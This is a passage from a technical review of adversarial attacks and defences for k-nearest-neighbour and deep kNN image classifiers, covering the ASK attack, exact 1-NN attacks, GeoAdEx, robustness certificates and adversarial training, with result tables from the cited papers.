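An attack on block 3 left 55.2% accuracy when the kNN classifier used features from block 4. Both baselines reduced accuracy further, to 50.5% and 50.8%, when they attacked the block the classifier used. The result also counts against Wang and colleagues' information-theoretic argument that an attack on any layer should transfer to the others. Block 4 computes its features from those of block 3, yet under this attack the classifier was far more accurate with block 4's features than with block 3's. The altered block 3 features must therefore have kept a good deal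 of class information that the kNN vote on them did not use.

Attacking both blocks is a good compromise. It came within 3.5 points of the best result in block 3 and within half a point in block 4.

### Attacking raw pixels

The attack also works without a network. Wang and colleagues tested it on plain kNN classifiers, using budgets of 40 and 60 brightness steps out of 255 (about 0.16 and 0.24 on the unit scale).

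| Dataset | $k$ | Clean accuracy | Budget 40 | Budget 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 95.5% | 76.42% | 70.5% |
| MNIST | 10 | 94% | 77.2% | 70.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 82.3% | 49.31% | 41.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 85% | 48.7% | 41.8% |

The MNIST figures probably overstate the classifier's robustness. A budget of 60 allows an $\ell_2$ length of up to 6.6, but Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 attack fooled a plain 5-NN classifier on all 100 test digits with perturbations of mean length 2.19. A perturbation of that length would fit within the budget if spread evenly over at least 87 of the 784 pixels. Their attack did not limit the change to individual pixels, so many of the perturbations may have been too concentrated to fit. Even so, seven digits in ten are unlikely to be truly safe at a budget of 60.

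The fixed reference points may be part of the reason, since such large changes to the image can replace many of its nearest neighbours. Classes are also less compact in pixel space than in a trained network's features, so the mean distance in the loss predicts the vote less accurately.

### Inputs that resisted

Wang and colleagues then compared the images that resisted the attack with those that did not, using the labels of each clean image's 50 nearest neighbours. All 50 neighbours had the same label for 86.89% of the images that resisted the attack, but for only 22.91% of those on which it succeeded. More than 95% of the neighbours had the same label for 93.57% of the first group and 33.88% of the second.

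The gap in cosine similarity between the most similar class and the runner-up was also larger for images that resisted the attack, averaging 0.1555 compared with 0.0519 for those it fooled. Wang and colleagues conclude that images in compact neighbourhoods of their own class are hard to attack, and add that these images usually have more distinctive features of their class.

An image with unanimous neighbours and a wide gap may resist the attack because it is so far from the decision boundary that no perturbation within the budget can change its label. Or it may be vulnerable, but the attack fails because the gradient fades where the loss is close to zero. With one rival class and a temperature of 0.03, the fading factor $1-p$ is 0.15 at a gap of 0.0519 and 0.006 at a gap of 0.1555. The images that resisted would therefore tend to have much smaller gradients, whichever explanation is right.

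For an attack on a single layer, true distance seems a more likely explanation than a small gradient. Signed steps don't depend on the gradient's size unless the gradient rounds to zero, which in single precision would take a gap of about 0.52, more than three times the average for images that resisted. The temperature test also supports this explanation. At a temperature of 0.3, a gap of 0.1555 hardly reduces the gradient, yet the attack was weaker than at 0.03. However, raising the temperature also spreads the attack over more wrong classes, which could have hidden a benefit from the larger gradient.

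The published results do not distinguish between the two explanations. Wang and colleagues could have tested them by repeating the attack on the resistant images with the log-odds, which does not fade. Success on an image would have shown that it was vulnerable all along. If the attack still failed, the image might be far from the boundary, or the search might have stalled for some other reason, such as a local maximum of the loss.

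### Later use and learned features

The attack seems to have only one later published use, by the same group. In *RAILS*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested eight attacks, including a customised version of this one, on DkNN, an adversarially trained network and a new defence inspired by the immune system. They found PGD the most damaging. If this was also true for DkNN on its own, it would weaken the claim that attacking a kNN classifier well requires a kNN loss. No other group appears to have replicated the original results.

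Researchers still use kNN votes as evidence that learned features are robust, often testing them with general-purpose attacks. *THAT* (2021) reports that a ResNet-152 without adversarial training kept 15% accuracy on ImageNet under ten steps of PGD when classifying by a vote of the 50 nearest neighbours, compared with 0.66% when using its softmax output. The paper concludes that nearest-neighbour methods resist PGD better, but the result is weak evidence for this unless PGD targeted the vote itself.

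The same problem affects features learned without labels. In their withdrawn 2019 paper, Sitawarin and Wagner found that kNN looked most robust on the features of an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. These features did better than those of every network trained with labels but without adversarial training. But the paper's attack was weak, so a stronger one might change the ranking.

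Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022) attacked image networks whose features were learned without labels, using the DINO method, in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*. PGD at a budget of 0.03 reduced accuracy to 0.0%, but it targeted a classification layer on top of the features. In a two-dimensional map of those features, the altered images still lay close to unaltered images of their true class. A kNN vote might therefore have labelled many of them correctly, though that would not show how well it resists an attack on the neighbours.

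An attack aimed at the neighbours has since succeeded on features from DINOv2, the successor to DINO. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) studied a detector of manufacturing defects that stores features from a few normal images. The detector divides a new image into small patches, measures each patch's distance to its nearest stored neighbour, and treats large distances as signs of a defect.

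This detector has no vote, so its score has a gradient, but Khan and Krawczyk found it too noisy to follow because the nearest neighbour keeps changing. They trained a small network to predict the distance and ran 20 steps of PGD on its output, raising the predicted distances of normal patches and lowering those of defective ones. They then measured how often the detector gave a defective image a higher score than a normal one. With four stored images and a budget of 8/255, this fell from 97.5% to 25.8% on MVTec-AD, a standard set of industrial images. Guessing would give 50%, so under attack the detector ranked most pairs the wrong way round.

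Khan and Krawczyk's method is closer to the imitation network than to the ASK attack, and it needs extra normal images (50 in their tests) to train the predictor. A soft minimum over the stored distances would also smooth the switches between neighbours, without any training. All their attacks used the trained predictor, so it is unclear whether the soft minimum would have worked as well.

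## How near surrogate attacks come to the smallest perturbation

A successful attack finds a perturbation that changes the label, but a shorter one may exist. For a 1-NN classifier on raw inputs, an attacker can calculate the shortest perturbation exactly and so measure how much longer a surrogate attack's perturbations are. For larger $k$, the exact calculation is usually too slow, so researchers compare the surrogate attack's perturbations with those found by partial searches and with guaranteed lower bounds on the shortest length.

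### The exact attack on 1-NN

A 1-NN classifier is wrong wherever some wrong-class example is closer than every own-class example. For each wrong-class example $x_j$, the exact attack looks for the shortest perturbation that gets the input into this position:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x+\delta-x_j\|_2^2\le\|x+\delta-x_i\|_2^2\ \text{ for every } i \text{ with } y_i=y.$$

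The term $\|x+\delta\|_2^2$ cancels, which leaves one linear condition for each own-class example:

$$(x_j-x_i)\cdot\delta\;\ge\;\tfrac12\bigl(\|x-x_j\|_2^2-\|x-x_i\|_2^2\bigr).$$

This problem is a convex quadratic programme, because it has a convex quadratic objective and linear constraints, so standard methods solve it in polynomial time. The attack solves one programme for each wrong-class example and keeps the smallest perturbation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* contrasts this with neural networks and tree ensembles, for which finding the smallest perturbation is NP-hard.

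In a two-dimensional example of the programme, the input is at (0, 0). Class A, the true class, has stored examples at (0, 3) and (4, −1), and class B has one at (4, 3). The perturbed input is at least as close to the B example as to (0, 3) if its horizontal coordinate is at least 2, and at least as close to the B example as to (4, −1) if its vertical coordinate is at least 1. The nearest point that meets both conditions is (2, 1), so the smallest perturbation has length $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$.

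In 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner described a simpler method for $k=1$. It moves the input in a straight line towards each wrong-class example until the label changes, then keeps the shortest move. The result is not optimal here, although they wrote that the method finds the optimal perturbation. The line from (0, 0) to (4, 3) reaches B's cell at (2, 1.5), after a distance of 2.5. The excess can be arbitrarily large. With the example at (4, −1) removed and the other two raised to (0, 30) and (4, 30), moving the input 2 to the right is enough to change the label, but the method moves it 15.1. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* pointed out the error later the same year.

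Moving to the nearest point of a single wall also fails. In the first version of the example, it leads to (2, 0), which is still closer to (4, −1) than to the B example. The attack has to consider corners where several walls meet, and in high dimensions many walls can meet at one corner. In a sample of 100 MNIST programmes, the solution lay on about 50 walls on average.

The same approach works for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, with a linear programme in place of the quadratic one, but it depends on how the classifier measures distance. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) studied classifiers that work like 1-NN but store a small learned set of examples. It showed the exact problem is solvable in polynomial time under $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets if the classifier uses Euclidean distance, and NP-hard under all three if it uses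 $\ell_\infty$ distance.

### Bounds from above and below

Any $\delta$ that meets the conditions for one wrong-class example is a successful attack, so its length is an upper bound on the smallest perturbation. A lower bound comes from the dual problem, which gives each condition a weight $\lambda_i\ge0$. Write $a_i=x_j-x_i$, and $c_i$ for the right-hand side of the linear condition. The dual is

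$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\sum_i\lambda_ic_i-\tfrac12\Bigl\|\sum_i\lambda_ia_i\Bigr\|_2^2.$$

No choice of weights can push this value above $\tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2$ for a $\delta$ that meets the conditions, because

$$\sum_i\lambda_ic_i\;\le\;\Bigl(\sum_i\lambda_ia_i\Bigr)\cdot\delta\;\le\;\tfrac12\Bigl\|\sum_i\lambda_ia_i\Bigr\|_2^2+\tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

Even roughly guessed weights therefore give a lower bound on the perturbation's length. In the two-dimensional case, weights of 0.4 and 0.2 give a dual value of 2.4, so every successful perturbation has a length of at least $\sqrt{4.8}=2.19$. The best weights, 0.5 and 0.25, raise the dual value to 2.5 and the bound to 2.24, which matches the length of the attack's perturbation. To certify an input, a defender must compute such a bound for every wrong-class example and take the smallest.

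With only one non-zero weight, the best bound is the distance from the input to a single wall:

$$\frac{\|x-x_j\|_2^2-\|x-x_i\|_2^2}{2\|x_j-x_i\|_2}.$$

For each wrong-class example, the defender uses the farthest such boundary. This certificate needs no optimisation, and in the two-dimensional case it guarantees that any successful perturbation has a length of at least 2.

The bounds also make the exact attack fast. An MNIST image has about 54,000 wrong-class examples, but the attack can skip any whose lower bound exceeds the shortest perturbation found so far. If it starts with the nearest wrong-class examples, it solves only 2.53 programmes per image on average.

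The table gives mean $\ell_2$ perturbation lengths from *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* for 100 correctly classified test images, and the total running time on MNIST. The surrogate is based on Papernot and colleagues' soft-min.

| Method for 1-NN | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-wall certificate (lower bound) | 1.370 | 1.073 | 102 |
| Exact attack | 1.491 | 1.128 | 178 |
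| At most ten programmes per image | 1.491 | 1.128 | 108 |
| Soft-min surrogate | 1.616 | 1.264 | 164 |
| Straight line, best of ten | 1.755 | 1.413 | 512 |
| Straight line to a class mean | 4.561 | 4.179 | 41 |

The surrogate's perturbations were 8% longer than the smallest possible on MNIST and 12% longer on Fashion-MNIST. The surrogate was hardly faster than the exact attack. It was slower than the version of the exact attack limited to ten programmes, which gave the same mean perturbation lengths as the full version to three decimal places, so an attacker who faces plain 1-NN has little reason to use a surrogate.

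Soft assignment did much worse in tests by Yang and colleagues, who ran PGD on a soft nearest-neighbour substitute for 1-NN. On nine two-class datasets, the attack's mean $\ell_\infty$ perturbation was 1.5 to 6.4 times the exact minimum. They do not explain the gap. The search may contribute as much to it as the surrogate does, since PGD works within a fixed budget and can return perturbations that are longer than necessary unless the attacker keeps retrying with smaller budgets.

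The exact method also gives the true robust accuracy. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* found that 1-NN keeps 72.94% accuracy on MNIST and 21.75% on Fashion-MNIST, and the certificates match the attacks. At a larger budget of about 0.16, the ASK attack left a 5-NN classifier with 76.42% accuracy on MNIST and 49.31% on Fashion-MNIST. The comparison is rough because the classifiers differed in $k$ and in clean accuracy, but the gap on Fashion-MNIST suggests that the ASK attack missed many errors on raw pixels.

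### Partial searches for larger k

For $k$ above 1, Yang and colleagues search only some of the cells. They take the 50 wrong-class examples closest to the input, find the order-$k$ cell containing each one, and solve a programme for each cell. With $k=1$, the perturbation this search found was at most about 4% longer than the exact minimum on all nine of their datasets. With $k=3$, it was shorter than the soft surrogate's perturbation on all nine.

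This search can miss the best cell however many examples it uses, because a cell need not contain a stored example. Suppose class A has examples on a line at 0, 0.5, 4.5 and 5, class B has examples at 1 and 4, and $k=3$. B wins the vote between 2 and 3, but no stored example lies there. The two B examples lie in cells classified as A, so the search skips the region between 2 and 3 and misses the perturbation of 1.5 that an input at 0.5 needs.

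In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner compared these cell searches with their own attacks. They used MNIST 3s and 5s, with 1,000 stored images of each digit and 200 test images. The table gives the mean $\ell_2$ length of the perturbations, with running times for 100 images in brackets.

| Attack | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact cell search | 2.4753 (30 hours) | – | – |
| Approximate cell search | 2.4753 (2 hours) | 2.9857 (11 hours) | 3.2473 (44 hours) |
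| 2019 sigmoid surrogate | 3.4337 (1 minute) | 3.9132 (1 minute) | 3.9757 (1 minute) |
| 2020 hinge surrogate | 2.7475 (5 minutes) | 2.9671 (5 minutes) | 3.0913 (5 minutes) |

At $k=1$, the hinge surrogate's perturbations were 11% longer than the minimum, and the sigmoid's were 39% longer. Some of that 11% may be unavoidable, because the hinge attack has to produce a valid image, while the cell search, as Yang and colleagues formulate it, can return pixel values outside the valid range.

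At $k=3$ and $k=5$, the hinge surrogate beat the approximate search by 0.6% and 5%. But the search itself gets worse as $k$ grows, so these margins don't show that the surrogate was close to the minimum. Sitawarin and Wagner expect the search's 50 cells to become a shrinking share of the cells that matter, and no exact result exists for either value of $k$.

The 30 hours are also a misleading measure of how long the exact attack takes at $k=1$. Sitawarin and Wagner ran Yang and colleagues' code, which solves a programme for every wrongly labelled cell. The method that skips most of these programmes took three minutes for 100 images, with thirty times as many stored images, though on a different machine. The surrogate's real speed advantage is at larger $k$, where skipping programmes no longer makes an exact search practical.

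### A lower bound for any k

The single-wall certificate extends to larger $k$ without any search over cells. Take two classes and $k=2q-1$, and let $w_{ij}$ be the distance from the input to the wall between own-class example $i$ and wrong-class example $j$ (zero if the input is already past it). The bound is

$$q\text{-th smallest over } j\ \text{ of }\ \bigl(q\text{-th largest over } i\ \text{ of } w_{ij}\bigr).$$

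To win a vote among three, for example, class B needs two examples that are each closer to the input than all but one of the A examples. For a B example to get that close, the input must cross all but one of the walls between that example and the A examples, so it must move at least as far as the second-farthest wall. Because two B examples must meet this condition, the second smallest of these distances across the B examples is a lower bound on the perturbation. In the five-point example from earlier sections, the bound is 0.3, which equals the true minimum. With more than two classes, the bound stays valid if all the wrong classes are treated as one.

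On real images, the lower bound soon falls well below the size of the perturbation that the best attack finds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* gives lower and upper bounds on the mean perturbation for MNIST 0s and 8s.

| | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=7$ | $k=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 2.268 | 2.230 | 2.201 | 2.193 | 2.183 |
| Upper bound | 2.494 | 3.089 | 3.417 | 3.636 | 3.786 |

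At $k=9$ the upper bound is 73% higher than the lower bound, although the paper calls the bounds tight. A surrogate attack that reached a perturbation length of 3.0 at this $k$ would beat the best known attack in the table, but the perturbation might still be more than a third longer than necessary.

### Searching outwards from the input

Sitawarin and colleagues developed GeoAdEx, a search that explores cells in order of distance instead of picking them in advance. It starts in the order-$k$ cell that contains the input and puts that cell's walls in a queue sorted by their distance from the input. It then repeatedly crosses the nearest wall left in the queue, checks which class the classifier assigns in the new cell, and adds that cell's walls to the queue.

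In the five-point example, the first wall is 0.15 from the clean input. In the cell beyond it, the neighbours vote two to one for A, so the search goes on to the next wall, at 0.3. Class B wins in the cell beyond that one, so the search stops with the correct answer. No closer error can exist, because the search has already crossed every nearer wall it could reach. If the search runs out of time, the distance to the last wall it took from the queue is still a lower bound on the smallest perturbation. Stopping after the first wall would prove that no perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes the prediction.

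Finding a cell's walls is the slow part. Crossing a wall swaps one of the $k$ neighbours for a new example, and Sitawarin and colleagues proved that the new example's 1-NN cell must touch that of one of the current neighbours. Finding which 1-NN cells touch is too slow in high dimensions, so the practical version tries only the $m$ stored examples closest to each current neighbour, which gives at most $k^2m$ candidate walls per cell. This can miss a wall, so the method doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation or a lower bound on its size. The perturbations it reports do cause misclassification, because it checks wrongly labelled cells against the full set of conditions.

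GeoAdEx can ignore distant walls when it starts from the 2020 hinge attack's result, which cuts its running time by 2% to 75%, depending on the dataset.

The hinge attack was stronger in every test than the other two earlier attacks, both partial cell searches. The table compares its mean $\ell_2$ perturbation with GeoAdEx's on 100 test points per dataset, averaged over ten random splits.

| Dataset | Hinge, $k=3$ | GeoAdEx, $k=3$ | Hinge, $k=7$ | GeoAdEx, $k=7$ |
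|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.4242 | 0.3646 | 0.5110 | 0.5134 |
| Covtype | 0.1931 | 0.1448 | 0.2528 | 0.2153 |
| Diabetes | 0.1055 | 0.0786 | 0.1259 | 0.1202 |
| Fourclass | 0.1079 | 0.1073 | 0.1129 | 0.1109 |
| Gaussian (synthetic) | 0.0442 | 0.0426 | 0.0463 | 0.0425 |
| Letters | 0.1128 | 0.1091 | 0.1127 | 0.1151 |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 0.1554 | 0.1509 | 0.1662 | 0.1692 |

At $k=3$, the hinge attack's perturbations were about a third longer than GeoAdEx's on Covtype and Diabetes, but only 3% longer on Fashion-MNIST. On average, GeoAdEx's perturbations were 11% shorter at $k=3$, 8% shorter at $k=5$ and 4% shorter at $k=7$. The decline may mean that the surrogate improves as $k$ grows, or that GeoAdEx covers a smaller share of the cells. At $k=7$, GeoAdEx's perturbations were slightly longer on three datasets, though the differences were within the confidence intervals.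 They presumably come from variation between runs, because a GeoAdEx search that starts from the hinge attack's result should never end with a longer perturbation.

The gap between the two attacks depends on how much the classes overlap. Where they overlap, small wrongly labelled cells can lie very close to an input, and an outward search is less likely to miss them. On synthetic data with heavily overlapping classes, GeoAdEx's perturbations were up to five times smaller than those of the earlier attacks. The hinge surrogate should therefore come closest to the minimum on data with well-separated classes.

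GeoAdEx is slow, sometimes taking about ten times as long as the next-best attack. When GeoAdEx was limited to about a second per input, at least one earlier attack was faster and better on the Australian and Diabetes datasets. With more time, GeoAdEx kept improving, while the others mostly did not.

### Certificates from distance gaps

A defender can certify some inputs using only their distances to the stored examples. Moving an input by $r$ changes its Euclidean distance to any stored example by at most $r$. If the nearest wrong-class example is farther away than the nearest own-class example by $g$, the move therefore narrows that gap by at most $2r$. *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) states the resulting theorem that 1-NN keeps its label under every $\ell_2$ perturbation shorter than $g/2$.

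In the two-dimensional case, the distances are 3 and 5, so the theorem certifies a length of 1. The single-wall certificate gave 2 and the true minimum is 2.24. Voráček and Hein prove that the wall bound is never worse, and for Euclidean distance the reason is visible in the formula. With $d_i$ and $d_j$ for the distances from the input to the two examples, the distance to the wall between them is

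$$\frac{d_j^2-d_i^2}{2\|x_j-x_i\|_2}=\frac{d_j-d_i}{2}\cdot\frac{d_j+d_i}{\|x_j-x_i\|_2}.$$

The last factor is at least 1 by the triangle inequality, and here it is 8/4 = 2. The two bounds are equal only if the input lies on the line segment between the two examples. Voráček and Hein also improve on the wall bound by excluding perturbations that leave the valid brightness range.

For larger $k$, Touza (2026), in *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning*, gives a condition under which all $k$ neighbours stay the same. Let $d_{(k)}$ and $d_{(k+1)}$ be the distances to the $k$-th and next-nearest examples. The set of neighbours, and so the vote, cannot change as long as

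$$2\kappa\|\delta\|_2<d_{(k+1)}-d_{(k)},$$

where $\kappa$ limits how fast distances change as the input moves. Touza needs this constant because the distances in question are learned and weight features differently in different places. For ordinary Euclidean distance, $\kappa$ can be 1.

In the five-point example, the third and fourth neighbours are 2.2 and 2.5 away, so the theorem certifies 0.15. This is half the true minimum, because the first swap of neighbours does not change the vote. With $k=75$ and 60,000 stored images, the 75th and 76th neighbours are likely to be almost equally far away. The certificate would then be close to zero even if the 75 neighbours and the next several thousand images all had the right label.

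The same argument gives a better certificate if the defender uses the distances that decide the vote. For two classes and $k=2q-1$, these are the distances to the $q$-th nearest example of each class, and no perturbation smaller than half their difference can change the prediction. In the five-point example this bound is (2.6 − 2)/2 = 0.3, which equals the exact minimum perturbation.

A large gap does little to increase the certified length if distances also change quickly. Doubling every distance doubles both the gap and $\kappa$, so the certified length stays the same. Touza trained the learned distances partly on the NCA objective and partly to widen the gaps between classes. Under the stronger of two levels of random noise, accuracy fell by 5.8 points on average with the learned distances, compared with 3.8 with plain Euclidean distance. Touza attributes this mainly to the NCA objective,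 which favours distances under which a single neighbour dominates.

### When a network computes the features

If the classifier compares network features, a distance gap certifies how far the features can move without changing the prediction. To convert this into a limit on pixel changes, the defender needs a Lipschitz constant $L$, a number such that an input change of length $r$ moves the features by at most $Lr$. A feature gap of $g$ then certifies perturbations shorter than $g/(2L)$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a similar rule for ordinary networks, based on the margin between the top two class scores.

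The resulting lower bound is usually much smaller than the true minimum. $L$ has to cover the most sensitive input and direction, even if neither is relevant to the image in question. The calculation also uses the worst case, in which the features move away from the own-class example and towards the wrong-class one, both at the maximum rate. The ordinary MNIST network in Sitawarin and Wagner's withdrawn paper could stretch a tiny change 26-fold on average, so $L$ must be at least 26, and a feature gap of 1 would give a lower bound of at most 0.019.

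*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks built to have a known Lipschitz constant $L$, points out that the certificates must also be large enough to use. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) applies Lipschitz training to classifiers that compare an input with a small set of learned examples. Such training could make the certificates more useful, but it does not help with a network already trained in the ordinary way.

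Voráček and Hein avoid the conversion by measuring the perturbation in feature space as well. Their distance compares images by a fixed network's features and matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. Their CIFAR-10 certificates cover perturbations up to a given size in this distance, so they do not give a robust accuracy for a pixel budget like those in the ASK experiments.

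The exact attack doesn't help with DkNN either, because the boundaries between cells are generally not flat in pixel space. The 2020 hinge attack's perturbation lengths for DkNN are therefore upper bounds on the smallest perturbation, with no comparable lower bound. The 11% excess measured on raw pixels at $k=1$ is a poor guide to the excess on deep features, where local minima can also stop the attack early.

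## Training a network against the worst case of the surrogate

A kNN vote on hidden features is only as robust as the features themselves. Wang and colleagues found that in an ordinarily trained network, DkNN's accuracy under attack drops sharply in the deeper layers. A defender can respond with adversarial training, which attacks each batch of training images and then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to classify the attacked images correctly:

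$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}J(\theta;x+\delta,y).$$

The usual choice for $J$ is the cross-entropy of the network's output, which ignores the neighbours. The ASK defence adds a term for them.

### Two attacks on every batch

Wang and colleagues attack each training image in two ways. One run of PGD maximises the cross-entropy at the output and produces $x^{\text{ce}}$. The other maximises the ASK loss $\ell_\lambda$ in a hidden layer and produces $x^{\text{ask}}$. The weight update then lowers both losses:

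$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)}\Bigl[J_{\text{ce}}(\theta;x^{\text{ce}},y)+\beta\,\ell_\lambda(\theta;x^{\text{ask}})\Bigr].$$

With $\beta=0$ this is ordinary adversarial training, and with a very large $\beta$ the network trains almost entirely against the ASK attack. Wang and colleagues used $\beta=1$ and a temperature of 0.1.

The ASK loss was applied to the fourth of the network's five blocks. This placement protected blocks 3 and 4 about as well as a loss on both, with less computation, but a loss on block 3 alone did not protect block 4. One likely reason is that backpropagation from block 3 never reaches the weights of block 4, so only the cross-entropy trains them.

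### Random reference points and summed exponentials

The ASK attack can search for an image's nearest stored examples just once because the network does not change. In training, every weight update changes the features, so an exact search would require recalculating the features of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images after each update. To save computation, Wang and colleagues take the reference points from a batch, with a fixed number from each class. They also attack these reference images, although the stored examples are clean when the classifier is in use.

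Wang and colleagues do not explain why the defence sums exponentials while the attack averages similarities, but the sum suits random reference points better. Suppose a class contains cars seen from the front and from the side. An attacked front view might have a cosine of 0.9 with one reference point from its own class, 0.1 with the other, and 0.6 with both points from a wrong class. At a temperature of 0.1, the averaged form gives a loss of 1.31, so training would pull the two views together even though the closest reference point already has the right label. The summed form gives a loss of 0.09, so training would leave them apart.

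For the wrong classes, the reference points most similar to the input contribute most of the sum. These points are the most likely to become its neighbours, so a random batch partly replaces a neighbour search.

### Accuracy under attack

Wang and colleagues compared the ASK defence with ordinary adversarial training and with adversarial training plus the soft nearest neighbour loss on block 4. The table shows DkNN's accuracy under the ASK attack, using the same architectures and settings as the tests of the attack at a budget of 8.

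| Data | Voting blocks | Adversarial training | With soft nearest neighbour loss | ASK defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 35.1% | 38.3% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 36.7% | 41.7% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 and 4 | 41.0% | 41.9% | 45.9% |
| Imagenette | 3 | 34.4% | 32.1% | 37.9% |
| Imagenette | 4 | 26.7% | 30.3% | 30.6% |
| Imagenette | 3 and 4 | 34.5% | 34.1% | 35.8% |

On block 4, the ASK defence beat adversarial training by 6.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.9 on Imagenette. It led the soft nearest neighbour loss by only 1.9 and 0.3 points. As in the attack experiments, the confidence intervals seem to cover only repeated tests of the same network, so retraining from a different random start could easily change the 0.3-point lead.

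The defence also made the network's own output more robust. The next table gives the network's accuracy without a kNN stage, under PGD on the cross-entropy loss.

| Data | Budget | Adversarial training | With soft nearest neighbour loss | ASK defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 58.34% | 59.2% | 65.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 43.53% | 43.9% | 52.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 31.65% | 30.9% | 40.36% |
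| Imagenette | 4 | 49.1% | 50.5% | 55.2% |
| Imagenette | 6 | 32.3% | 34.9% | 40.2% |
| Imagenette | 8 | 19.6% | 23.1% | 29.9% |

These gains are larger than those for DkNN, so the vote adds less after ASK training. On Imagenette at a budget of 8, the vote on block 4 kept 30.6% accuracy under the ASK attack and the network alone kept 29.9% under PGD. After ordinary adversarial training, the corresponding figures were 26.7% and 19.6%.

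Wang and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks with the older kNN attacks. Under the 2019 radius attack, DkNN's accuracy on block 4 was 68.1% with the ASK defence and 50.8% with adversarial training. This 17-point gain is misleading, because the ASK attack reduced the ASK-trained classifier's accuracy to 43.6%. At least 24.5% of the images were therefore vulnerable but survived the radius attack, compared with at least 14.1% on the adversarially trained network. Perhaps ASK training pushes wrong-class examples further outside the radius, where the sigmoid is nearly flat.

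Under the imitation attack, the gain on block 4 was only 2.9 points (53.4% against 50.5%). This attack was unusually effective against the network trained with the soft nearest neighbour loss, leaving it at 41.15%, slightly below the 41.7% under the ASK attack. The ASK attack is therefore not always the strongest of the three.

Finally, Wang and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy part of their defence with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. At a budget of 8, adding the ASK loss to TRADES raised DkNN's accuracy from 30.62% to 36.92% on block 4, but only from 37.56% to 38.3% on block 3. At a budget of 4, the gains were 2.8 points on block 4 and 0.5 points on block 3. The ASK loss therefore helps with more than one form of adversarial training. At a budget of 8, however, the TRADES version was weaker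 than the original ASK defence on every combination of blocks.

### Other possible sources of the gain

Differences in training could account for part of the improvement. Wang and colleagues do not state whether they trained the ASK networks with the same small budgets as the baselines (4 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on Imagenette). Training with a larger budget usually raises accuracy under attack at a budget of 8 and lowers it on clean images. Figures for clean accuracy would help to rule this out, but Wang and colleagues report only that there was no "appreciable loss".

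The length of training also affects robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against ten steps of PGD. Its accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was 45.91% at the best point in training but 39.45% at the end. This drop of 6.5 points, known as robust overfitting, is almost as large as the ASK defence's gain on block 4. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they tested each network at its best point or at the end of training.

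Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the attacker maximising the same loss that the network minimises. The ASK defence has this setup for both of its losses. In Robey and colleagues' alternative, the attacker maximises a class margin, as BETA does, while the network minimises the cross-entropy on the resulting image. The best accuracy was no higher, at 45.22%, but accuracy was still 45.00% at the end of training.

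The ASK defence could make the same change by maximising $\log(S_j/S_y)$ for each wrong class $j$ and keeping the ASK loss for the weight update. This might prevent some overfitting, but a low ASK loss would still not guarantee a low kNN error.

### Raising the loss instead of lowering it

Frosst and colleagues trained networks with the opposite sign. On clean images, they minimised

$$J_{\text{ce}}-a\sum_{\text{hidden layers}}\ell_{\text{sn}},\qquad a>0,$$

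which raises the soft nearest neighbour loss in the hidden layers. The network has to mix the classes there and still separate them at its output. Frosst and colleagues call this mixing entanglement. They argue that it encourages the hidden layers to group images by features that several classes share, and that it reduces overfitting.

Test accuracy rose slightly on all four datasets. The averages cover 100 runs for CIFAR-10 and four for the others.

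| Data | Average, ordinary | Average, classes mixed | Best, ordinary | Best, classes mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.82% | 99.16% | 98.83% | 99.23% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.25% | 91.06% | 90.42% | 91.48% |
| SVHN | – | – | 87.63% | 88.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.71% | 89.90% | 90.78% | 91.22% |

The published SVHN averages are probably a copying error, because they are higher than the best runs and match the CIFAR-10 averages. On CIFAR-10, Frosst and colleagues ran an automatic search that tried both raising and lowering the soft nearest-neighbour loss, and after 64 training runs it had settled on raising it.

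They then tested DkNN's credibility on images attacked with one gradient-sign step or with many small ones. Ideally, credibility should fall with accuracy as the attack grows stronger. Credibility followed accuracy more closely in the networks with mixed classes, including when the attack came from another network. In these networks, the hidden layers tended to place attacked images away from real ones, where they had fewer neighbours from the predicted class.

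Mixing the classes does not seem to be enough on its own to improve calibration. Frosst and colleagues also tried raising the triplet loss, which compares an image with one example of its own class and one of another, but this did not improve calibration on MNIST. In a two-dimensional test, raising the triplet loss packed the points densely around a circle, while raising the soft nearest neighbour loss spread them out.

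These attacks all targeted the network's output. Unlike Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 attack on ordinary MNIST features, none looked for neighbours that would give a wrong label high credibility, so the better calibration might not hold against an attack that did.

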